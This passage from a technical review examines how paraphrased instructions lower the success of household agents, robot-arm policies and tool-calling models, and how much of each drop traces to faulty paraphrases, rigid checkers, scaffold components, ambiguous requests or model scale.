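2. After every step, it compares the name with the labels the agent has seen so far. It represents words as lists of numbers, or vectors, that place related words close together, and measures distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The closest label, say "book", is the best match.
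3. It limits how distant a label may be. The limit starts at zero, so only an exact match counts, and grows by 0.04 per step. This leaves time for a real "novel" to turn up.
4. It estimates the probability *p* that an unseen object would be a worse match than the current best. To do so, it fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to the distances of the labels within the limit. If *k* places remain unexplored, the best match survives with probability *P* = *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.95, that is 0.60 with ten places left and 0.90 with two.
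5. It decides by a weighted random draw whether to commit, so that the chance of having committed by any step equals the highest *P* so far. If *P* rises from 0.60 to 0.90, a name still undecided has a 75% chance (0.30 / 0.40) of being settled at that step. Once it has settled both names, the agent reads "put a book in the sidetable".

| Agent | Synonyms, before and after | All rewordings, before and after |
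|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 12.1 → 57.6% | 61.8 → 77.4% |
| StraTA-7B | 15.0 → 44.3% | 62.5 → 72.8% |
| StraTA-1.5B | 7.0 → 56.1% | 53.2 → 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 31.7 → 52.8% | 60.1 → 64.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, prompted | 44.2 → 56.5% | 63.8 → 66.8% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no training and adds 0.4 milliseconds per step. Waiting before swapping a label matters, because a greedy version that always swaps in the closest label seen so far raises GiGPO-7B's success rate to 41.9% on synonyms but lowers it from 89.2% to 62.5% on requests that needed no swap.

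The probability calculation seems to matter less. When BINDIntent ignored unexplored places, so that only the slowly growing limit made it wait, GiGPO-7B's overall rate was 77.2% instead of 77.4%. It did better on synonyms and worse on familiar names, so the calculation would help more when users mostly call things by their usual names.

BINDIntent leaves much of the problem unsolved. GiGPO-7B still succeeds on only 57.6% of requests with synonyms, compared with 88.9% of requests with familiar names, and the method does not address requests phrased as questions or hints. It also lowers the success rates of prompted models with 14 billion parameters or more by about 3 to 4 points on requests that already used the right names. In ScienceWorld, the overall gain was only 2.1 to 3.4 points. The method depends on an environment that lists objects under short labels and reveals which places are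 still unexplored. A household simulator provides this information, but the open web has no comparable list of unexplored places.

### Robot arms and renamed objects

ALFWorld-Para's scheme of changes comes from *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an earlier robot benchmark by some of the same researchers. *LIBERO-Para* tested vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. It used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that all start from the same scene, so a model can identify the task, such as pushing a plate or turning on a stove, only from the instruction.

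The scheme has ten ways of changing the action and three of changing the object. Used alone or combined, these give 43 types of paraphrase, and 4,092 paraphrases in total. The models had seen one fixed instruction per task in training.

| Model | Loss in points | Success, original wording | Success, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 22.8 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.2 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
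| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 32.4 | 96.1% | 63.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on these tasks | 33.2 | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| X-VLA | 35.7 | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 51.9 | 98.2% | 46.3% |

The success rate of a seventh configuration, a version of π0.5 with most of its weights frozen during training, fell from 78.6% to 39.1%. Again, renaming the object lowered success the most. Depending on the model, success was 20 to 51 points lower when the paraphrase replaced the object's name, even with a common synonym such as "range" for "stove". Phrasing the request as a question or hint cut average success from 82.7% to about 48%.

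Kim and colleagues suggest that objects matter more because the arm has only a few possible actions, and most objects allow only one or two of them. The stove on this table, for example, can only be turned on, whatever verb the instruction uses.

They also compared the arm's path in each failed run with the average path of successful runs. Between 80% and 96% of the failures were further from that average than any success. Most failures therefore began with misunderstanding the instruction, rather than with poor execution of the right task. Distance alone doesn't show whether the arm was doing another task or wandering.

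A plain success rate also treats easy and hard paraphrases alike, so the study weights each success by how far the wording had moved:

*PD* = 1 − (*S*_K + *S*_T) / 2

*S*_K measures how closely the content words match in meaning, and *S*_T measures how similar the two sentences are in grammatical structure. With this weighting, VLA-Adapter's score falls from 46.3 to 36.1 because many of its successes came on paraphrases close to the original. π0.5's score falls less, from 71.4 to 65.4.

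More recent models still have trouble with the same paraphrases; *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates from 51% to 82%. The model that performed best under the disturbances in LIBERO-Plus, a suite that mostly changes what the robot sees, ranked only fourth on paraphrases.

### Voting across paraphrases

If one phrasing misleads a policy (a model that controls a robot), asking it several ways and taking a vote might help. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tried this with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ten instructions. At every step they gave it the same camera image with several phrasings and carried out the proposed movement that lay closest to all the others. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, in which the robot must pick out the right one of two black bowls by its position. Each method had 250 attempts:

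| What the policy acted on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The training instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| A vote among three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Whichever of the three it was most confident about | 57.6% |
| A vote among four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| A vote among three paraphrases and the training instruction | 68.8% |

Voting among three paraphrases was not clearly better than using one. Adding the training instruction helped, but a user wouldn't know that instruction, and a policy that has it does better using it alone.

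The reason is that voting removes random error and leaves shared error in place. Li and colleagues write the movement proposed under phrasing *k* as

*A*_k = *a** + *b*_k + *ε*_k

where *a** is the right movement, *b*_k the steady error that the phrasing causes, and *ε*_k random noise. Averaging over many phrasings shrinks the noise. It removes the steady errors only if they point in different directions, and here they mostly didn't. The four samples from one paraphrase fit this account, since voting among them gained 10 points over acting on that paraphrase directly and still ended 28 points short of the training instruction.

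Training on paraphrases solved the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps, which took about an hour, on the same demonstrations with 210 different phrasings. Success with a paraphrase rose from 47.6% to 83.6%, equal to success with the training instruction. Success with phrasings held back from training also reached 83.6%, up from 57.6%. A control model given the same amount of extra training on the original instructions reached only 50.8% on the paraphrases, so the improvement came from the varied wording rather than the extra training. In LIBERO-Para, by contrast, quadrupling the number of tasks had not helped OpenVLA-OFT.

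Rewording can also have little effect because the model ignores the instruction. To test for this, Li and colleagues gave each policy the instruction for a different task and counted how often it still did the original one. The retrained OpenVLA did so only 2.8% of the time, so it was still using the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger related model, did so 96% of the time on LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals the task, and never on LIBERO-Goal. Paraphrases lowered its success rate by 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal and had no clear effect elsewhere. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT similarly succeeded on 99.0% of reworded LIBERO-Object tasks but only 53.2% of reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks.

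The 10.4-point loss is far smaller than the 33 points that the same model lost on the same tasks in LIBERO-Para. Li and colleagues told their rewriter to preserve every object reference, so the smaller loss supports the view that renamed objects cause most of the drop in success. One author later judged that 78 of the 240 rewrites changed the task, but excluding those did not move any of the main losses outside its margin of error.

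Even with familiar nouns, the success rate of the weakest policy, base OpenVLA, fell 14.8 points on LIBERO-Spatial when single words changed and 48.0 points when the sentence structure changed.

### What carries over to larger agents

These agents depend heavily on exact wording because they were trained on unusually few phrasings, with 12 templates in ALFWorld and ten fixed sentences per robot policy. General-purpose models learn from many ways of saying the same thing, so rewording is unlikely to lower their success rates as much. Li and colleagues concede that even robot policies may depend less on the training instruction if they learn from varied language. Some developers already train on more varied instructions. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), for example, expands 40 robot instructions into 800, including synonyms for the objects.

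Larger systems can also put a language model between the user and the part that acts. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner turns free-form requests into simple commands, so the part that moves the arm never receives the user's wording. The planner must then handle rephrased requests correctly. Matching a request to the nearest training sentence isn't reliable, and Li and colleagues found that it failed for a quarter of their restructured instructions.

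Of the systems covered here, the prompted models in ALFWorld are the closest to general agents, and they had no templates to memorise. Mistral-Small-3-24B's success rate still fell from 76.5% to 44.2% when the objects were renamed, which makes it hard to attribute the whole problem to narrow training. The model is small by current standards, so the drop is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a leading model.

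Office software can create the same situation as the closed drawers. For example, a user might ask for "the March invoice" when the file is called "bill_0314". An agent that finds the bill has to decide whether to use it or keep searching for something called an invoice. A capable agent can open the file to check or ask the user, but neither the household nor the robot experiments tested an agent with those options.

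## When the drop comes from the test and not from the model

An agent can do worse on reworded requests even if its model interpreted them all correctly. The rewording may have changed the task, or the checker may reject a correct result because it is written differently. Software between the user and the model may parse the new wording incorrectly. The original request may also have left something out, so the agent was already guessing before the rewording. Any of these can look like sensitivity to wording, and in some experiments they explain most of the drop.

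### Paraphrases that change the task

The robot experiments by Li and colleagues show why a similarity score is a poor way to check that two instructions mean the same thing. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 candidate paraphrases of 40 robot instructions, and each had to pass two tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 compared the candidate with the original and had to reject it if it added or dropped an object, imposed a new constraint such as a speed, changed the goal, or introduced or resolved an ambiguity.

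The other test required the cosine similarity between vectors representing the two sentences to exceed 0.55, where 1 is the maximum.

The two tests rejected 118 candidates, 115 because of the judge and three because of the similarity score. One candidate told the robot to drop an object that the original told it to place. The judge rejected it, although its similarity to the original was 0.93.

Raising the threshold above 0.93 would have caught "drop" but also thrown out most of the valid restructured sentences. The general rewordings that Li and colleagues kept had an average similarity of 0.91, restructured sentences 0.86 and conversational versions 0.81. Similarity scores tend to reflect shared words and topics, so one changed word that alters the outcome can lower the score less than a harmless change of sentence structure. In the booking example, replacing 14 March with 15 March changes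 one character but puts Dana on the wrong flight.

A strict similarity threshold can also hide a real effect of wording. For base OpenVLA, the weakest policy, paraphrases closer to the training instruction tended to do less harm (a correlation of 0.47). Keeping only very similar paraphrases would therefore have made this policy look more robust than it is. For π0.5, similarity didn't predict the drop in success.

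Changing one verb in an instruction can change what the user is asking for. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that models asked to "write" a function often call a tool, but can reply in plain text when "write" is replaced with "discuss". The plain-text reply is sensible because the request is different, but an experimenter who treated the two verbs as interchangeable would record it as a failure.

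Language-model judges also miss changes of meaning. The judge in this study had passed all 78 paraphrases that one of the study's authors later rejected. On LIBERO-Goal, base OpenVLA lost 36.8 points overall, 55.8 on the rejected paraphrases and 31.8 on the rest. The faulty paraphrases therefore inflated the measured effect, but most of it remained without them. The rejections rest on the judgement of that one author, who knew the study's hypotheses.

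### Checkers that accept only one form of an answer

A paraphrase can preserve the task but lead to an answer that the checker doesn't recognise. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) found that this was the main reason for a large drop. They had Llama 3.1 70B reword 200 single-turn requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. One author reviewed 50 of the rewordings and found no change of meaning.

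| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 |

One request for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days was reworded to say "Miami,FL". Agents given the reworded version entered the location as "Miami, FL". The checker marked this valid call as wrong because it accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL" alone, but not "Miami, FL".

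Between 70 and 90% of the errors on reworded requests were mismatched argument values like this one. Llama 3.1 70B failed 17.5% of the reworded requests, so that share would be 12 to 16 percentage points, about the size of its 14-point drop. If all of those values were acceptable, its success rate would be 95 to 98%, about the same as with the original wording. Some of the values were probably real mistakes, so this is an upper limit on the checker's effect. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the checker, but they left regrading with a more flexible one to later work.

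In another experiment, the agents received the original requests along with extra tools related to the task. Success fell by only 1 to 8% in relative terms, but many of the new failures were calls to the wrong function, which even a more tolerant checker would mark as wrong. This smaller drop is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the models than the larger drop from changing the requests.

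Some benchmarks are more prone to this kind of error than others. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent can copy flight numbers and payment identifiers from the database, so the customer's phrasing should have less effect on how the agent writes them.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument about question answering. They suspected that rigid scoring caused much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the wording and the requested answer format. They scored most of the answers twice, once by the benchmark's usual rules and once by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

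On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25 and 90% under the usual scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A rule-based checker that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave equally stable rankings on MATH, so the improvement doesn't require a language model as judge.

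Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may result more from how models are evaluated than from a flaw in the models. Their results support this more strongly for average scores than for individual questions. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers received the same grade. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Rigid scoring can't explain this variation, because people graded the answers. Some of it may be chance, since the study didn't rerun unchanged prompts.

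The experiment also didn't involve agents. A judge can overlook an odd answer format, but a booking system may reject a malformed call and leave the ticket unbooked.

### Software that misreads the request

In some agents, a separate component reads the user's request first and gives the model instructions. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, show that rewording can cause such a component to fail while the model still performs well. They gave Qwen3-235B a procurement plan with 15 steps, some of which had to wait for others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every required step and no others.

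The agent kept track of the plan in one of four ways. It had the conversation alone, the conversation with an accurate checklist, or the conversation with a directive for each request, such as "already done" or "execute it now". In the fourth version, software also blocked any action that broke the plan. Another model then reworded the requests, and the same 64 episodes ran again:

| What the agent had | Original wording | Reworded |
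|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directives | 92% | 58% |
| Directives and blocking | 100% | 78% |

Rewording had no clear effect on the first two versions but seriously hurt the performance of the other two. The difference came from the matcher, a component that identifies which step each request refers to so that the software can issue the right directive. It identified the right step for all 1,216 requests in their original wording and for about 97.6% of the reworded ones. Nearly all the errors came from replacing "place the main equipment order" with "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher matched to a neighbouring step that also involved equipment.

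The agent then received a directive saying that the step was already done or not yet possible, and it obeyed. With blocking, 14 of the 64 episodes failed. In 12 of them the agent missed a required step, and in 11 of those 12 it answered the first missed request by naming a different step. A few misread requests caused so many failures because one missed step fails a whole episode.

The matcher is a call to Qwen3-235B. The same model understood which step the user meant when it read the same phrase in the plain conversation. One likely reason for the difference is that the matcher's prompt contains only the list of steps and the latest message. The plain conversation gives no sign that Qwen3-235B can't handle paraphrases, though someone who saw only the drop from 92% to 58% might conclude that.

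The method of rewording also mattered. In an earlier check on a slightly different brief, Zhang and colleagues only rotated among the benchmark's own three phrasings of each request, and the version with blocking scored 98%, compared with 97% before. A test that used paraphrases from the benchmark's own templates would not have revealed the problem.

### Requests that were unclear from the start

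Suppose Dana has a Visa and a Mastercard on her profile, the request says "pay with her saved card", and the checker accepts only the Visa. The agent may usually choose the Visa because it comes first in the list. A paraphrase such as "charge a card she has on file" also allows either card, but it may lead the agent to choose the Mastercard more often. The success rate then falls, and the fault lies with the checker rather than the paraphrase, because neither request specifies the Visa.

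Zhang and colleagues' original brief left out a one-sentence rule that each step should happen only once. When the user mentioned a finished step again, agents often treated this as a new order and repeated the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning turned on, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes under this brief and in all 32 after the researchers added the rule. Without reasoning, its successes rose from 4 to 11, so the missing rule explained only some of its failures.

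They also added requests that could refer to either of two available steps. The agent should have asked which one the user meant, but it went ahead with a step in 31 of 111 cases in the plain conversation and in 45 with the checklist. They didn't test whether another phrasing would have changed the agent's choice, so the link between these guesses and wording is an inference, though a plausible one, because an agent that doesn't ask has little but the phrasing to guide its choice.

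Agents have similar trouble when the unclear text is background guidance. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with manuals, demonstrations and instructions that could be incomplete, outdated or ambiguous, and reported critical failures.

Missing information doesn't seem to explain the losses on the Princeton team's airline tasks, though, because removing the ambiguous requests did not reliably improve robustness.

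### When failures outside the model still count

A company choosing between agents should count the full drop from 92% to 58%, because a user who asks for "the major equipment acquisition" and gets no equipment has a problem whichever part of the system caused it. A researcher comparing language models should not attribute the full drop to the model, because the same model would do better with a different scaffold.

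Whether the Miami requests would also fail in real use depends on the tool. An incomplete list of accepted answers in a benchmark doesn't harm users, but a real weather service might also reject "Miami, FL". *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives an idea of how much such strictness can reduce accuracy. Its tools normally matched the agent's approximate names to the exact identifiers in a knowledge base. Without this matching, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash on one set of questions fell by 17.8 percentage points when it planned one step at a time. If a tool requires exact names, a change of wording that leads the agent to use a slightly different name could cause a real failure.

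The fix can also lie outside the model. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed tool descriptions and parameter names and added distracting tools. Qwen3.5-9B then made the right call on 59.0% of 200 requests. A second identical attempt raised this only to 61.0%, but software that detected invalid calls and reported the errors to the model raised it to 79.5%. The software wouldn't catch a valid call for the wrong day.

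The argument about users doesn't apply to paraphrases that change the task. If a user tells a robot to "drop the bowl" and it does, the user got what they asked for. Unclear requests are common in real use, and an agent that guesses instead of asking for clarification has a weakness. Rewording exposes that weakness, but a better test would check whether the agent asks.

### Checks that separate the causes

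To find out whether faulty paraphrases caused a drop in success rate, people who don't know how the agent performed should compare each paraphrase with its original. The author who reread the robot instructions asked whether a robot that followed the original exactly would also have followed the paraphrase exactly. Researchers can then recalculate the drop using only the pairs that pass this check. More than one person should do the comparison, since a single person may be too strict or too lenient.

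If researchers suspect that the checker caused the drop, they can regrade the saved runs with one that accepts equivalent answers. They need to regrade runs from both the original and the changed versions, because a more tolerant checker may raise both scores. They should also compare some of its decisions with people's, as Hua and colleagues did, in case it accepts wrong answers. When a change alters the form of the correct answer in a known way, researchers can update the answer key to match. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did this when they renamed a tool's parameters, so that a correct call under the new names still counted.

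Running the same model on the same reworded requests without the matcher reveals whether the matcher is failing. Logs of what each component passed on also help locate the error. *Judge Reliability, Propagation Cascades, and Runtime Mitigation in AgentProp-Bench* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as τ-bench report a single score for the whole run, which can't show where a failure began.

Researchers can check whether missing information caused the drop by adding the same detail to both the original and the paraphrase, for example by naming the Visa card, and running both again. If the gap between their success rates closes, the agent's guesses about that detail were probably causing it. If both success rates rise but the gap stays the same, the missing detail made the task harder but doesn't explain the effect of the wording.

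## Whether stronger models are less sensitive to wording

A "stronger" model can be one with more parameters, a newer one, or one that scores higher on the task. Two studies from early 2026 use different meanings of the word and seem to disagree about whether strength helps. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task. De Zarzà and colleagues argue that more parameters don't make a model more robust. Neither result is as conclusive as it sounds. When two models of different sizes have similar scores on the same tasks before rewording, the larger one is usually less sensitive to wording, though there are few such comparisons. The evidence that newer models are less sensitive is even weaker.

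### Consistency on tasks a model has mastered

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open models on six datasets, which range from classifying film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They took 100 questions from each and ran every question in 24 configurations. These combined two versions of the prompt template, two or four solved examples, two temperatures and three levels of noise: none, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or a random string at both ends of the prompt. Their main measure is

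*OutputConsistency* = (number of questions with the same answer in all 24 configurations) / (number of questions)

A wrong answer counts as consistent if the model gives it every time.

Consistency rose with performance, which explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across all pairs of model and dataset. On IMDB, where all nine models scored between 95 and 97%, each gave the same answer in every configuration for 81 to 94% of the reviews. A similar pattern held between datasets in ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables. The researchers conclude that models will become more robust as they improve, and that measuring robustness separately may deserve less effort.

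Much of this correlation would appear even if wording had no effect. Suppose a model knows the answers to two thirds of the four-option questions in a test and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 75% and is consistent on about 67% of the questions, because it will almost never guess the same option 24 times. If it knows 96% of the answers, it scores 97% and is consistent on 96%, so consistency rises with performance even though wording affects neither result.

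The study compares its results with a random baseline, but that baseline assumes the model has the same chance of success on every question. At a 75% success rate, the baseline predicts consistency of about 0.1% (0.75²⁴). The guessing model's consistency would be 67 percentage points higher.

The performance score is also an average over all 24 configurations, so a model that fails under some of them scores lower on both performance and consistency. A score from one familiar wording leaves out failures under other wordings. Someone who saw only the household agent GiGPO-7B's score in the training wording would think it had mastered its tasks, although by the study's definition it never had.

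ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies, so a model that nearly always fails can get a high robustness score. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness score, 0.63, but solved only 4% of the questions.

Wording was only a small part of what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues changed. They reworded one template per dataset but not the questions, and switching templates had no statistically significant effect on average accuracy in any of the six datasets. They caution that their conclusions may not apply to closed models or tool use. Zhang and Guo's follow-up did include tools, and the extra effect of rewording on a new model was similarly small on the tasks the model could handle and on competition maths.

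### What the figure of 79.6% measures

De Zarzà and colleagues describe a "scale-robustness inversion" in their test of seven models on 19 reasoning problems. Their main example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which they report 79.6% "invariant responses", more than for any larger model. This is the share of cases in which the similarity between the model's solution and a reference solution changed by less than 0.05, not the share in which the answer stayed the same.

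The reported percentages correspond to counts out of 152, or 19 problems in eight versions each. They therefore include the unchanged copy of each problem and a version with contrasting scenarios, which the researchers say does not strictly preserve meaning.

Three of the model families have a larger and a smaller member:

| Model | Average score | Cases that moved by less than 0.05 | Average size of change |
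|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% | 0.143 |

The larger model is steadier in two of the three families by the measure that gives 79.6%, but in only one by the average size of the change. The Qwen3 pair is the only one in which the smaller model is steadier on both measures. The study lists no statistically significant difference between models of the same family, and with only one run per version, chance could easily account for a gap like the one between the two Qwen3 models.

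These results support the cautious claim that size does not guarantee robustness, but they don't show that larger models are more fragile.

### The same effect looks smaller near the ceiling

Comparing drops in success rate is difficult when the models start from different levels. One way to see the problem is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

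log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has log-odds of 2.94. If a rewording lowers the log-odds by 1 in every case, success rates change as follows:

| Original wording | Reworded | Loss in points | Prompt robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 12 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 27% | 23 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 87% | 8 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 | 0.98 |

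A rewording that lowers one agent's success rate from 95% to 87% and another's from 50% to 27% cuts the odds of success by about the same factor for both, even though the first agent looks much more robust. The first agent may just have had easier tasks. The robustness ratio rises with each row of the table, so it will tend to favour whichever model scores higher.

Log-odds are not always the fairer scale, however. Suppose an awkward phrasing makes an agent misread the request on one attempt in ten, and every misreading ends in failure. Success then falls from 50% to 45%, or from 95% to 85.5%. The higher score loses more percentage points, but both scores fall by a tenth. If rewording works like this, a small drop from a high score is evidence that the agent reads language better. Misreadings probably do work partly this way, since nothing may alert the agent to its mistake.

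Agents with the same average score can also differ in how much a rewording lowers it. Suppose two agents both score 50%, but one has a 50% chance of success on every task, while the other has a 99% chance on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest. If a rewording lowers the log-odds of success by 1 on every task, the first agent's score falls to 27% and the second's only to 49%.

A comparison at equal difficulty therefore has to look at single tasks. A researcher could run each model several times on the original wordings, pick the tasks that it solves about half the time, and then compare originals with paraphrases in new runs. Both models would start with the same room to fall. A statistical model can use all the tasks at once:

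log-odds of success = *a*_m − *d*_i − *w*_m*x*

Here *a*_m is the ability of model *m*, *d*_i is the difficulty of task *i*, and *x* is 1 for a paraphrase and 0 for the original. The quantity of interest is *w*_m, the amount by which rewording lowers the model's log-odds of success.

Picking tasks that each agent solves half the time has its own drawback, because the stronger agent's tasks are likely to be longer and may give a misreading more chances to cause errors. Comparing two models that score about the same on the same tasks avoids this.

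### More parameters at similar scores

A few published results come close to that comparison:

| Larger and smaller model | Test | Starting scores | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | within 1 point, about 94% | 78% and 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | 19 reasoning problems | 0.441 and 0.445 | 64.5% and 27.0% |
| Qwen3-235B and 30B | 19 reasoning problems | 0.529 and 0.514 | 69.7% and 79.6% |
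| Llama 3.1 405B and 70B | Financial questions (FinQA) | 36% and 37% | 0.49 and 0.49 |

The steadiness figures use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row. The two gpt-oss rows come from the two studies that are supposed to disagree, yet in both, the larger model was much steadier than the smaller one and performed nearly the same. The result on the 19 problems is less certain because a limit on output length may have cut off some solutions.

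*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* tests agents with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on household tasks. In two pairs, the smaller and larger agents were trained with the same method and started with success rates within 2.4 points of each other, and the larger agent lost less when the instructions were reworded. In the other two pairs, the larger agent started far ahead. It lost a smaller share of its successes but more in log-odds, so which agent looks less sensitive to wording depends on the measure used.

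Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on model size in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which covers 50 open models. To see why a model favours the correct answer, they split the log-odds it gives that answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, such as "NOT", "lay" and "eggs" in a question about which animal does not lay eggs. They then changed the letter case or separators in the prompt template and measured how much the influential contributions moved, rather than how many answers changed. The score runs from 0, for no change, to 2, if all of those contributions vanished or reversed.

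The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the lowest-scoring model changed a lot internally. Within a series, larger models scored lower. Instruction-tuned models scored lower than versions without the tuning, and adding one solved example to the prompt also lowered scores. A smaller check with paraphrased and reordered instructions led to the same conclusions.

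Qin and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were less steady than ordinary models, even when the number of parameters in use was similar. They suggest that a changed prompt may send the text through different parts of the model. "More parameters" is also ambiguous because it can refer to all of a model's parameters or only those in use. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the steadiest model in the test by de Zarzà and colleagues, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

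This score doesn't depend on passing or failing, so the ceiling on success rates can't produce the trend. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer failed tasks, because most of the influential contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

In studies that score models on single questions, larger models are not always less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that paraphrasing prompts could raise median performance by up to 5.5% for Llama 3 8B, but by only 2.8% for the 70B version. On questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that changing the prompt format moved accuracy by 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.6 for the 32B version. Among Gemma-3 models, accuracy moved more for the 27B version (5.9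 points) than for a smaller one (3.9 points).

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts was 0.133 for Llama-2-chat 7B and 0.156 for the 70B version. The larger model also had a higher average score, and it scored 9% with its worst prompt and 55% with its best. As a low score rises towards 50%, the same shift in log-odds changes it by more percentage points, so the wider spread doesn't show that the larger model was more sensitive to wording.

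### Newer models, and where the evidence stops

Rabanser and colleagues found modest gains in prompt robustness among the latest models, but part of that trend may be a ceiling effect. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku loses a far larger share of its successes than GPT-5.5, but the losses are closer in log-odds, at about 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.3 for GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku solved so few questions that the remaining difference could be due to chance. Gupta's comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash adds little evidence, because both models started with similar success rates and lost similar amounts.

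*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of wording for models released in mid-2026. It turns 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The eight models tested include GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026. Each model completed the original and the changed version of each task three times, in separate runs.

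One of the 13 changes replaces a scientific term with an equivalent. In the paper's illustration, a question about chlorine-37 gives 37 as the "nucleon number" instead of the "mass number". Both terms mean the total number of protons and neutrons. The agent takes "nucleon number" to mean neutrons alone, so it reports 37 neutrons instead of 20. When later asked to check its result against the stated value, it finds a total of 54 instead of 37 but does not reconsider the term.

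Replacing a term early in a task lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 points, and replacing one late lowered it by 9.6. Lyu and colleagues suggest that late changes leave less opportunity for correction. These losses are larger than they look because the models started with high success rates. On another part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 solved about 95% of the unchanged tasks, and a fall of 9.6 points from that level is a loss of about 1.2 in log-odds.

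The main comparison between models combines results for replaced terms with results for changed units, changed symbols and missing conditions. Claude Opus 5 lost 4.3 points on this mixture, while the other seven models lost 9.0 to 11.9. GPT-5.6 lost 11.9 points, slightly more than the 11.2 lost by the older GPT-5.5. Missing conditions change the task, so Claude Opus 5's smaller loss could come from noticing them rather than from handling unfamiliar terms. Claude Opus 5 also graded every model, although the grading was blind and a success counted only if human reviewers agreed.

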